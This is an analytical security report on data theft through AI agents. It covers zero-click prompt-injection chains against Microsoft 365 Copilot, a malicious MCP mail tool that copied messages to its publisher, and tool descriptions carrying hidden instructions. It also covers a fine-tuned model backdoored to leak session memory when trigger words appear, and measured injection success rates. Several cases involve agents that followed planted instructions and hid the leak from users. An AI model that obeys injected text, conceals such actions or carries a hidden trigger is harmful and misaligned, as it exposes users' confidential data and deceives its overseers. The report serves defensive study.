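Vitaly Simonovich of Cato presented the latest attacks on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three chains that use emails to steal data without a click. Each begins as EchoLeak did. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, the employee leaves it unread, and Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary work question. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Copilot could then gather any confidential information the employee had permission to see. The chains differ in how they send the data to the attacker.

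With the first flaw, the browser automatically loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Bing's servers passed the data in the image's address to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar channel in June, but it needed a click to deliver its instructions. Cato's researchers avoided the click by putting the instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 15 November.

The second channel is a saved file. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and store them in OneDrive or SharePoint. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the attackers got Copilot to save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers requested that address when they processed the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended,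 even if the employee never opened the document.

Microsoft's safeguards around Copilot's answers did little to stop this chain. A content security policy works in a browser, and this chain did not use one. An employee watching the chat closely would not have noticed anything, because the request came later, from Microsoft's own infrastructure. The general idea was not new to the researchers. Reddy and Gujral record that Aim had explored fetches by SharePoint's servers in early 2025, before settling on Teams. Microsoft fixed the saved-file flaw on 11 November 2026.

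The third channel is Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in a sandbox that is supposed to be cut off from everything else. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. Cato's researchers broke that isolation, and code running in the sandbox sent confidential data straight to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 September.

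This third failure differs from a deceived classifier because a sandbox is supposed to block every connection, whatever an attacker gets the model to do, and Microsoft had assured customers in writing that it did. A classifier judges language and will sometimes be wrong, so a careful company would plan for its mistakes. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, although Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those products.

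The sandbox flaw's CVSS score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. An easy remote attack that exposes confidential data beyond the flawed component scores 7.4 if it needs some action by the victim. The same attack scores 8.6 if it needs none. Other combinations of attack characteristics can produce these scores, but the most likely explanation for the increase is that Microsoft came to accept that the attack was zero-click.

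| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Data within reach | How the data left | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Mail and files the employee could open | Image address, fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click one link | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive | Image address, fetched through Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
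| CoSnitch (Copilot Web) | Open one link | Connected mail, drives and calendar | Copilot's own web requests | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Anything the employee could open through Copilot | Code that escaped network isolation | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | The same | The same | Link in a document, fetched by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 |
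| ReLeak, image | The same | The same | Image address, fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

### Whether Copilot has become safer

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if companies believe this, but the order of events supports much of the criticism. Aim had shown in January 2025 that a permitted Microsoft service could carry data past the content security policy. Varonis found the same weakness in Bing and, in June 2026, advised security teams to treat any permitted domain that fetches URLs on request as a potential leak. Cato could still get data out through Bing that summer.

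Varonis says that SearchLeak depended on all three of its weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped the attack by fixing any one. Microsoft classifies the flaw as a command injection but doesn't specify which parts it changed. It may have stopped Copilot from following instructions in links and left some of Bing's fetching as it was. That would have stopped SearchLeak, but a researcher who found another way to give Copilot instructions could still use Bing to send data out.

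Microsoft's injection classifier missed EchoLeak's email, and Faisal reports that the company's protections against cross-prompt injection failed to block any of the three ReLeak chains. Researchers publish the attacks that get through, so we can't tell from these cases what share of attempts the classifier stops, and it may well catch most crude ones. But a determined attacker could get past it in 2025 and again in 2026, so a company should not rely on it as the only barrier between an outside email and its files.

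Persistent attacks also take less human effort than before. Cato's researchers directed AI agents to devise tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. A refusal normally protects the data, but in this process it also gives the attacker's software information it can use to improve the attack. The earlier figures for resistance to prompt injection therefore matter less against an attacker who can automate this work than against one who writes each email by hand.

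The number of disclosures is also a bad measure of progress. Researchers can report more flaws in a product even as it becomes safer, because more of them are looking and they have better tools. Some flaws also never get a well-known name, such as another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for which Microsoft published an advisory on 7 May 2026.

Copilot has also changed. Two of ReLeak's three channels depended on its ability to create files and run code, and each such ability gives data another possible way out. Microsoft could have repaired every flaw that researchers reported in 2025 and still have had a product with more outbound channels in 2026. The same customer files are at risk either way, but ReLeak's saved-file and code channels are evidence of new features shipped with too little protection more than of old repairs that failed. The Bing channel is clearer evidence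 that Microsoft did not learn from earlier flaws.

The strongest point in Microsoft's favour is its record of repairs. It fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and all three ReLeak flaws on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. If companies had needed to install the fixes themselves, many would have kept running the vulnerable version for months after the fixes came out.

The same arrangement makes customers depend on how quickly Microsoft fixes flaws. Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The sandbox fix therefore took between four and seven weeks, but the other two took roughly three months. The Bing channel took the longest, even though SearchLeak had already drawn attention to Bing. By UNU's dates, CoSnitch took about eight months to fix, from Varonis's report in December 2025 to August 2026. During those periods, customers had no patch to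 install and generally didn't know they needed one.

No known theft took place in those periods. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence that EchoLeak was exploited. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributed a stronger claim to Microsoft, that bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data. Microsoft marks SearchLeak as not exploited, and its advisory for CoSnitch does the same. Cato said on 3 December that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak and no real attacks using it. At that point, two of the three flaws still had only reserved entries in the public vulnerability register, without details.

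Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Victims would have had trouble noticing any of these attacks, so a lack of complaints proves little, and Cato can see only a small part of what happens to Microsoft's customers. Microsoft is much better placed to know, because in most of the chains its own servers sent the final request to the attacker, and it could search their logs for the pattern once researchers had described it. Its two advisories from 2026 list "No" under exploitation, without explaining what the company searched or how far back. That answer is probably right, since a large theft would tend to surface through extortion or a sale of the data, but a small and careful one might not.

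Outsiders already use one part of these methods, the link that fills in a prompt when someone clicks on it. Microsoft reports "numerous real-world attempts" to use such links to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. In its illustration, a finance chief clicks a button to summarise a blog post, and weeks later the assistant recommends a particular cloud provider for a contract worth millions. The people behind these links wanted favourable recommendations rather than company files, but they got their instructions into the assistant in the same way as SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

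## A mail tool that copied every message to its author

A mail tool called postmark-mcp, which appeared in September 2025, sent a copy of each message to the person who had published the tool. The tool's own code made the copy, so the leak happened even when an agent used the tool exactly as intended. The attacks on Copilot, by contrast, all relied on a model following an attacker's text.

### Three days of releases

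Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. Its MCP server, whose code is on GitHub, lets an agent send mail through a customer's account. Postmark had never published the server on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, so the name was still free there. According to Postmark, someone with no connection to the company took the name.

The fake package copied Postmark's real code. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release to 15 September, and the early versions sent mail normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put the publisher's address in the blind-copy field of outgoing messages. Version 1.0.18, released the same day, still contained that line.

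The security company Koi made the theft public on 25 September, after its software flagged the change in the tool's behaviour. Its researchers asked the publisher for an explanation and got no answer, but the package disappeared from npm. Copies already installed would still forward mail until someone uninstalled them.

By Snyk's dates, all the clean releases came out within about two days, which is too short for many people to come to depend on a tool. That doesn't fit Koi's account of betrayed trust, in which the tool worked well for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routine before it began copying their mail to its author. The publisher may well have planned the theft from the start and used the early releases to make the package look established.

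### Why the agent and the user noticed nothing

Suppose an agent uses the tool to remind a customer about an overdue invoice. The model supplies the inputs the tool requires, which are the customer's address, a subject and the text of the reminder. In the code that Snyk published, the tool itself added the blind-copy address after receiving the model's call. It then reported success and repeated only the recipient and subject that the model had supplied.

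The model's context therefore contained no sign of the theft. A user who inspected the call before approving it would have found nothing wrong. The customer couldn't see the extra recipient either, because mail programs hide blind copies from other recipients.

A network filter would also have had trouble catching the copies. The tool handed each message to Postmark's real service, which delivered both the original and the copy, so the only connection leaving the company's network went to a service the company meant to use. Snyk advised companies to block the publisher's domain at the edge of their networks, but that would probably not have stopped the copies, because they went out from Postmark's servers. The log of sent mail was the place to look, and Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to check it.

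The theft was also narrower than some descriptions of it. The tool could only send mail, not read an inbox, although Koi wrote that users were handing over control of their "entire email flow". The hidden line was in the function for ordinary messages, not the separate one for messages built from a template, which companies often use for receipts and password resets. Attachments to ordinary messages also went to the publisher, so a client list sent as a spreadsheet would have leaked in full.

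### How much mail the tool could have copied

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the publisher. It started with 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% of them were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day, and 300 × 50 = 15,000

Koi presented this as a guess, and its first step is the weakest. npm explained in *numeric precision matters* in 2014 that the registry counts every completed download of a package, including those by build servers, mirrors that copy the registry and robots that collect new packages for analysis. npm warned that the figures don't measure the number of users, and they certainly don't measure the number of organisations, since one company can download a package many times.

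The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) put total downloads at 1,643. The package was on npm for only about ten days, so Koi's phrase "every single week" can hardly refer to more than one week.

Automated downloads could account for that entire total. In 2026, the security company Tenable published test packages on npm and counted their downloads. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that automated systems typically downloaded each new version 100 to 150 times, even when only the version number had changed. Koi counted 15 clean versions of postmark-mcp, and versions 1.0.16 and 1.0.18 bring the number to at least 17. At 100 downloads each, that makes 1,700, slightly more than the package's total. The rate may have been lower in September 2025, but the download count is not good evidence that the tool had any real users.

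No data supports the other two assumptions. If nine in ten downloads were automated and Koi's 20% applied to the rest, 30 organisations would have used the tool and the publisher would have received 300 to 1,500 emails a day. The estimate could also be too low, because npm doesn't count installations from a local cache, and a single company whose agent sends automatic notices could produce thousands of messages a day.

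Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeated the estimate but changed 1,500 downloads to 15,000 users. The extra zero is probably a mistake, because the article kept the figure of 300 organisations, and 20 per cent of 15,000 is 3,000.

Postmark could have produced a much better figure for the amount of stolen mail, because every copy passed through its servers with the same address in the blind-copy field. Its statement gives no count, and neither Koi nor Snyk names a victim. The published code is strong evidence of how the theft worked, but nobody has shown how much mail the publisher received.

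### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

A malicious tool can also attack the model by carrying instructions in its description. Researchers at Invariant Labs named this tool poisoning in April 2025. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the instructions arrive with the tool rather than in an email. The instructions are in the model's context from the start, even if the agent never calls the tool.

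Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a coding agent. The first used a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its full description included instructions for the model to supply the contents of certain private files as an extra input. The agent read a private login key and a settings file that often holds passwords for other MCP servers, and passed both to the tool. Cursor prompted the user to approve the call, but the dialog box didn't show the whole input, so the user couldn't see the key.

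The second experiment is closer to office work. The researchers connected Cursor to a trustworthy mail tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a different address for technical reasons. The agent never ran that tool, but it still sent its mail to that address, even when the user had named another recipient, and didn't mention the change.

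In the postmark-mcp theft, the model made a correct call and the tool misused it. Invariant's experiment had a similar result, but there the model made the wrong call and the mail tool carried it out as written. Software that compared the recipient in each call with the one the user had named would have caught the theft in Invariant's experiment but missed the one by postmark-mcp.

Invariant gave no success rates, and the models it attacked are now old. Newer models have had more training to resist injected text, so they probably follow such descriptions less often.

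Invariant also warned that a server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. In another demonstration that April, a tool looked harmless at first, but its description later changed to one that made an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a trusted WhatsApp tool.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security dated 12 August 2026, describes a real campaign that used this idea. The attacker offered an MCP server called productivity-suite, with one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. Both worked normally for the first three calls. After that, the server returned new tool descriptions containing instructions for the agent to search for login keys and cloud credentials and hide the search from the user. Someone who tried each tool once before approving the server would have found nothing wrong.

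The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account made 23 proposals in 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden file on the developer's computer, and two were submissions to directories or listings. When Pillar checked, 19 proposals were closed and four were still open, and no project had merged any through GitHub's usual process.

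Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that somebody tried this attack outside a laboratory, but not that it worked. It also targeted developers' keys rather than customer records, although a cloud key can give access to the database where a company keeps those records.

### How well scanners recognise a malicious tool

Companies and registries can scan a tool's code before anyone installs it. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by producing thousands of malicious tools and running six detectors on them.

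Researchers list 13 kinds of malicious tool behaviour, five of which breach confidentiality. A tool can send its input to an attacker, much as postmark-mcp did, or save the input in a local file for later collection. It can send out files that hold the agent's memory, document store or passwords. It can also search the computer for stored credentials, or use the ones it finds to make requests in the victim's name.

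Several of these attacks reach data that the agent never gave the tool. A tool that runs on the employee's computer usually has the same access to files there as the agent, so a currency converter can also read a customer list. A tool on a remote server normally gets only what the agent sends.

Hu and colleagues had coding models write the malicious functions. A separate program ran each function in a closed environment with fake data, and kept it only if it did the intended harm and its structure differed enough from earlier examples. This produced 100 tools for each behaviour, or 1,300 in all. The researchers then inserted these functions into 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and every one did both its advertised job and the malicious one.

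Despite their safety training, four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced working malicious tools at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 cents per tool. At that price, an attacker can replace a tool as soon as scanners start detecting it.

Of the six detectors, VirusTotal checks code with many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep search it for risky patterns. Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group built the other three for agent tools, using language models to read the code and its description. The table gives the detectors' results for the two thefts most relevant to an office agent, which were hidden in real tools, and their false alarms on 70 collections of harmless communication tools.

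| Detector | Missed tools that send out their input | Missed tools that send out local files | False alarms on honest communication tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 16.8% | 12.7% | 61.4% |
| Semgrep | 62.6% | 59.9% | 15.7% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 46.9% | 49.0% | 47.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 13.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66.0% | 35.8% | 25.7% |
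| Alarm from any of the six | 9.3% | 7.5% | 65.7% |

VirusTotal's failure is unsurprising, because antivirus programs rely heavily on recognizing known malware, and all of this code was new. Bandit flagged most of the tools that stole data, but also most of the harmless ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that existing detectors have limited effectiveness. That is fair across all 13 behaviours, but Cisco's scanner was much better at recognising tools that send data out, and it rarely raised a false alarm. It was much worse at detecting other behaviours, and missed 90% of the altered tools that searched for stored credentials.

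Combining all six gave the highest overall accuracy, 81.4%. That is lower than the 86% a scanner would have scored by labeling everything malicious, because the test set had about 7,000 malicious tools and only 1,147 harmless collections of code.

Probably none of these results carry over to postmark-mcp. The tools in the experiment sent data to a separate address over the network, which a scanner can recognise as odd in a tool such as a calendar. But a mail tool has to send messages, and it is normal for one to add a blind copy. To recognise the theft, a scanner would have to detect that nobody had asked for this recipient. Hu and colleagues recommend work in that direction, on detectors that compare a tool's stated purpose with what its code does.

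### How common malicious tools are

The best surveys cover agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Unlike a remote MCP server, a skill runs on the user's computer with the user's privileges. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two public registries that did not vet their listings.

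A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates. Liu and colleagues ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The registries removed all 157.

The true share was probably higher. Liu and colleagues did not run the other 94,093 skills, and they ran each candidate only a few times, for at most a minute. A skill that waited longer before misbehaving, as the Deadbugz server did, could have gone undetected.

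*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in another registry, ClawHub. They made up about 20% of everything there, roughly 125 times the share that Liu and colleagues found. The difference is most likely because a few prolific attackers account for most malicious skills, so the percentage depends on whether one of them has recently flooded the registry. Even in Liu and colleagues' sample, one attacker had made 54.1% of the malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used the same trick of requiring the user or agent to install a fake extra component first.

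Most of these attackers wanted credentials or control of the computer. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), the largest groups among 82 disguised skills were malicious installers and skills that stole credentials. One skill, more like postmark-mcp, routed financial queries through the attacker's server, which received the portfolio identifiers and any login tokens that came with them.

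None of this shows how many MCP servers are malicious. The servers have no central register, and the same program can run on many machines. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources to find 640 working servers that anyone could reach over the internet, and warned that samples from code repositories give a biased picture of real exposure. It tested those servers for security weaknesses, not for whether their authors meant harm.

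Because malicious tools are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose a company considers 10,000 tools and 0.16% of them, or 16, secretly send out their input. At the rates in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the six detectors together would catch 14 or 15 of the malicious tools but also flag about 6,500 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner alone, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6% across all categories, would catch about 14 and flag about 60 harmless ones. A security team can check about 75 tools by hand but would soon start ignoring 6,500 warnings.

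### What registries, pinning and code review catch

Checking who published postmark-mcp would have exposed it at once, because Postmark's own documentation didn't list the npm package. npm didn't make that check, and other impostors have taken advantage of this. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of dangerous packages, describes one that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database and sent out details about the user's computer as soon as they installed it.

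A genuine publisher's name doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe either. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious releases of an MCP server under the name of Postman (a different company from Postmark). Even a company that carefully approves every tool it knows about can end up running one that nobody chose. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes malicious npm packages that installed their own MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor.

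Databases of known malware help only after somebody has reported the package. OSV's entry for postmark-mcp, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), is dated 26 September, nine days after the first malicious release. Routine checks for known vulnerabilities, exposed passwords and licence problems found nothing in version 1.0.18, according to ReversingLabs' security report *postmark-mcp*, which does include a malware warning.

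Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing any new release, because researchers usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. That wait would have been too short for postmark-mcp, since Koi's report came eight days after version 1.0.16. A two-week wait would have been long enough, but it would also delay urgent security fixes in legitimate tools, so a company would need a way to make exceptions.

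Version pinning means setting software to use one exact release and ignore later ones. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have stayed safe, but one that first installed the tool on 18 September and pinned the current release would have kept using the version that copied its mail. Pinning keeps code from changing, but someone still has to check that the pinned code is safe. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers used a related trick, planting code that appeared to come from GitHub's own official tool, so teams that pinned it would have passed every check.

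Pinning a package also doesn't help against a remote server like the one in Deadbugz, because the company has no copy of the code and the operator can change it at any time. Invariant and Fogel both recommend pinning the tool's description too. The agent's software stores a fingerprint of the description when the user approves the tool, and asks for approval again if the text changes. This would have caught Deadbugz after the third call but missed postmark-mcp, because copying the messages required no change to the description.

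Code review would have caught both postmark-mcp and Deadbugz. Snyk found only one notable change between the last clean version of postmark-mcp and 1.0.18, an unexplained email address that a reviewer could easily spot. The Deadbugz server's source code was public, including the threshold of three calls and the malicious text. But postmark-mcp went through at least 17 releases in three days, and few companies read every update to every tool. With a remote server, the reviewer also has to trust that the server is running the published code.

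Even a perfect test for malice would leave some dangerous tools in use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates the intent behind a skill from the access it has, and cites earlier research in which skills with harmless content were still risky because they had too much authority. For example, a mail tool with no malicious intent behind it can send a client list to any address.

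## Experiments in which ordinary web tools carried the data out

A tool that opens web pages can leak a client list as easily as a mail tool can, because the agent can include the list in the address of a page it requests. Researchers have tested this with agents whose web tools worked as intended. In two of the experiments, instructions on a web page misled the agent's model, and in another, the attacker had trained the model to steal data.

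### A blog post that asked for a company secret

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could search a company's knowledge base and fetch web pages. The knowledge base contained a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post, where a human reader would not see them, and asked the agent to summarise the post. The instructions told the agent to look up the secret and open a web address containing it. The researchers ran the server at that address, so they could count the secrets that arrived.

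The outbound channel, which Rall and colleagues call a web search tool, could send the secret to the attacker only because it would open any address the model gave it. A tool limited to querying one search company would have sent the secret to that company, not the attacker.

The researchers used 89 templates for the hidden instructions, each in 12 versions including the original. They tried every version once on each of 28 models, for 1,068 attempts per model. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts and accounted for about a third of all successful attacks. The next most vulnerable model, Inception's Mercury, leaked it in 29.1% of attempts. Fifteen models leaked it in fewer than 2% of attempts, and six of those, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4, never did.

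The original, plainly worded templates succeeded more than 12% of the time across all models, and rewording or encoding them usually made them less effective. Rall and colleagues think such disguises would still help attackers get past a filter, but they couldn't test this because their agent had none. Several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The 405-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 leaked in 0.1% of attempts and the 70-billion version in 6.0%, but among Qwen3 models the larger one leaked far more often, at 28.3% compared with 8.2%. Leak rates depended more on which company made the model than on its size, and Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's good results to how it trains models to prioritize some instructions over others. They didn't test that explanation, and the OpenAI models in their sample were all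 either "nano" or open-weight versions. A low score can also mean that a model was too weak to complete the theft, which required several tool calls in the right order.

The setup favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, which a real attacker would have to get into the search results, and they added no defences beyond the models' own. But they also tried each version only once and did not adapt their attacks when a model resisted.

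A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The 1,068 attempts were variations on 89 templates. If each template counts as one test, the attack success rate on new templates could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison describes a demonstration by Abi Raghuram in which hidden text in a PDF got Notion's agent to send out client data through its search tool. The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models that never leaked data in Rall and colleagues' test.

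### A harmless summary and a hidden request

Many assistants fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation, and the preview's text automatically enters the model's context. In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested whether instructions in such a preview could make an agent leak data. They ran the agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put a fake secret in its context. The user's message always asked for a summary of the linked page.

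The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through a redirect, and told the agent to send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer contained nothing suspicious, because the leak and the answer are separate outputs. The model first writes a tool call, and the surrounding software runs it, which sends the secret to the attacker. The model then writes the summary the user asked for. The summary can be accurate, since the agent did read the page, and a filter that checks it for confidential data will find none. The evidence is in the record of tool calls, which few users read.

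The 88.1% figure counts all runs in which the agent contacted the server, including any in which it sent no secret. With instructions to send the whole secret, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in 232 of them. With instructions to send pieces of the secret, it contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, but it's unclear how often it leaked sensitive data. Lan and colleagues report sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of these runs, but in at least one of the first three requests in only 15.8%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, so at least one of them is wrong.

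Lan and colleagues also tested several defences against the simplest form of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, the agent leaked every time. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced leaks to two-thirds of runs. Blocking every address outside an approved list stopped all 30 attempts.

Two filters that checked outgoing requests for secrets also let none through, but those results are harder to trust. The agent attempted a leak in only 23.3% of runs with one filter and in none with the other. These filters check requests after the model has written them, so they shouldn't change how often the model attempts a leak. Something else probably differed between the runs.

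This experiment was even easier for the attacker than Rall and colleagues'. The agent didn't have to find the secret, its standing instructions covered little beyond how to call tools, and its model was small and old. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That is possible, but Rall and colleagues found no such pattern, and developers train newer models to resist injected text. The user also asked about the malicious page in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone only mentions a link.

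### A model that an attacker trained to steal

An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of web pages. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for download as a specialist for some profession. The model behaves normally until a question contains certain words common in that profession, such as "caregiver" and "support". It then retrieves details about the user and earlier conversations from the agent's session memory and puts them into what looks like a routine search request. The request goes to a server posing as a reference service, which replies with relevant material, so the user still gets a helpful answer.

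Zhang and Pei built this backdoor into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, for live-streaming, dementia care and computer science education. They tested triggers of one to five words with 1,000 questions for each combination of model, subject and trigger length. The models made both the memory query and the outbound request in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. On 5,000 general questions with no trigger deliberately added, the backdoor activated at most 1.2% of the time, and at most 0.3% if it was built to respond to a trigger of two or more words. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

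Vetting the tools would not reveal this attack, because their code and descriptions contain nothing for a scanner to find. The memory tool returns what the model requests, and the web tool opens the address the model supplies, as they would for an uncompromised model. The malicious behaviour is spread across the model's billions of weights, which no reviewer can read like a program. A filter for injected text doesn't help either, because the theft doesn't need any. The filters that Zhang and Pei tested examined only search results, but the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

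Ordinary testing could easily miss the backdoor too. At a false activation rate of 0.1% to 0.3%, a company that asked the model 1,000 general questions would see about one to three thefts, and only if it was recording outbound requests. Testing with its employees' real questions would be much more likely to expose the backdoor, since the attacker chose the trigger to match those questions.

The server's replies can also prompt the model to get more information from the user. Zhang and Pei estimate that five rounds of conversation would yield about 7.8 of the 10 details in a user's profile. They calculated this from the success rates of the separate steps and assumed a cooperative user, so they treat it as an upper bound.

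*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) fairly describes the experiment as strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. Zhang and Pei used invented profiles in a closed environment and did not report finding such a model in circulation. The attack also needs an agent that can read structured memory and contact an unapproved server. It is most relevant to companies that download specialist models and run them with their own tools. A company that gets a commercial model directly from its developer avoids the risk of a stranger's altered copy, but it still has to trust the developer.

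### What this means for commercial agents

None of these experiments tested a complete commercial office agent, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often one would leak data. They do show that an attacker can steal data through a legitimate web tool if the model has access to private data and can choose the address the tool contacts. EchoLeak and ReLeak showed that real products can have the same weakness, even with several layers of protection.

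Some commercial products restrict the addresses their tools can open. Willison (2026) describes one such restriction in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned, a rule that would have blocked the direct requests in all three experiments. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison says Anthropic has since removed the exception.

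*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes attacker-owned sites that got browsing agents to give away sensitive data simply by asking for it, without hidden text or injected instructions. The researchers tested twelve recent models with three kinds of agent software. Even a model that passes every injection test can therefore leak data to such a site.

### Measured success rates on frontier models

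The security firm Gray Swan has tested stronger models in a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants planted instructions in material such as emails, code and web pages to make an agent do something harmful. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to conceal the attack. The attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

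The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates for theft alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also passed the test of the visible answer. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The harmful-action rates are more relevant to a company worried about theft, because a client list that has been sent out is still leaked even if the agent honestly reports what happened.

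Contestants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew which tool call they needed to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The scenarios also covered other harms, such as sabotaged code, so the rates are not specific to data leaks.

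Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents together with the software they run with in real use. The bounty's results should be more informative about commercial products than tests of models alone.

### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

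1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts, the same as for repeated extraction questions, and passes 50% after 69.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
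| 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in OpenAI's tests of hidden attacks. As TechRepublic points out, that rate isn't the probability of a breach in a real product, and neither are the results of the formula.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because an attack that has failed once is more likely to fail again. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

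Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives more recent figures from a benchmark Gray Swan built from its contests, using 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
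| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
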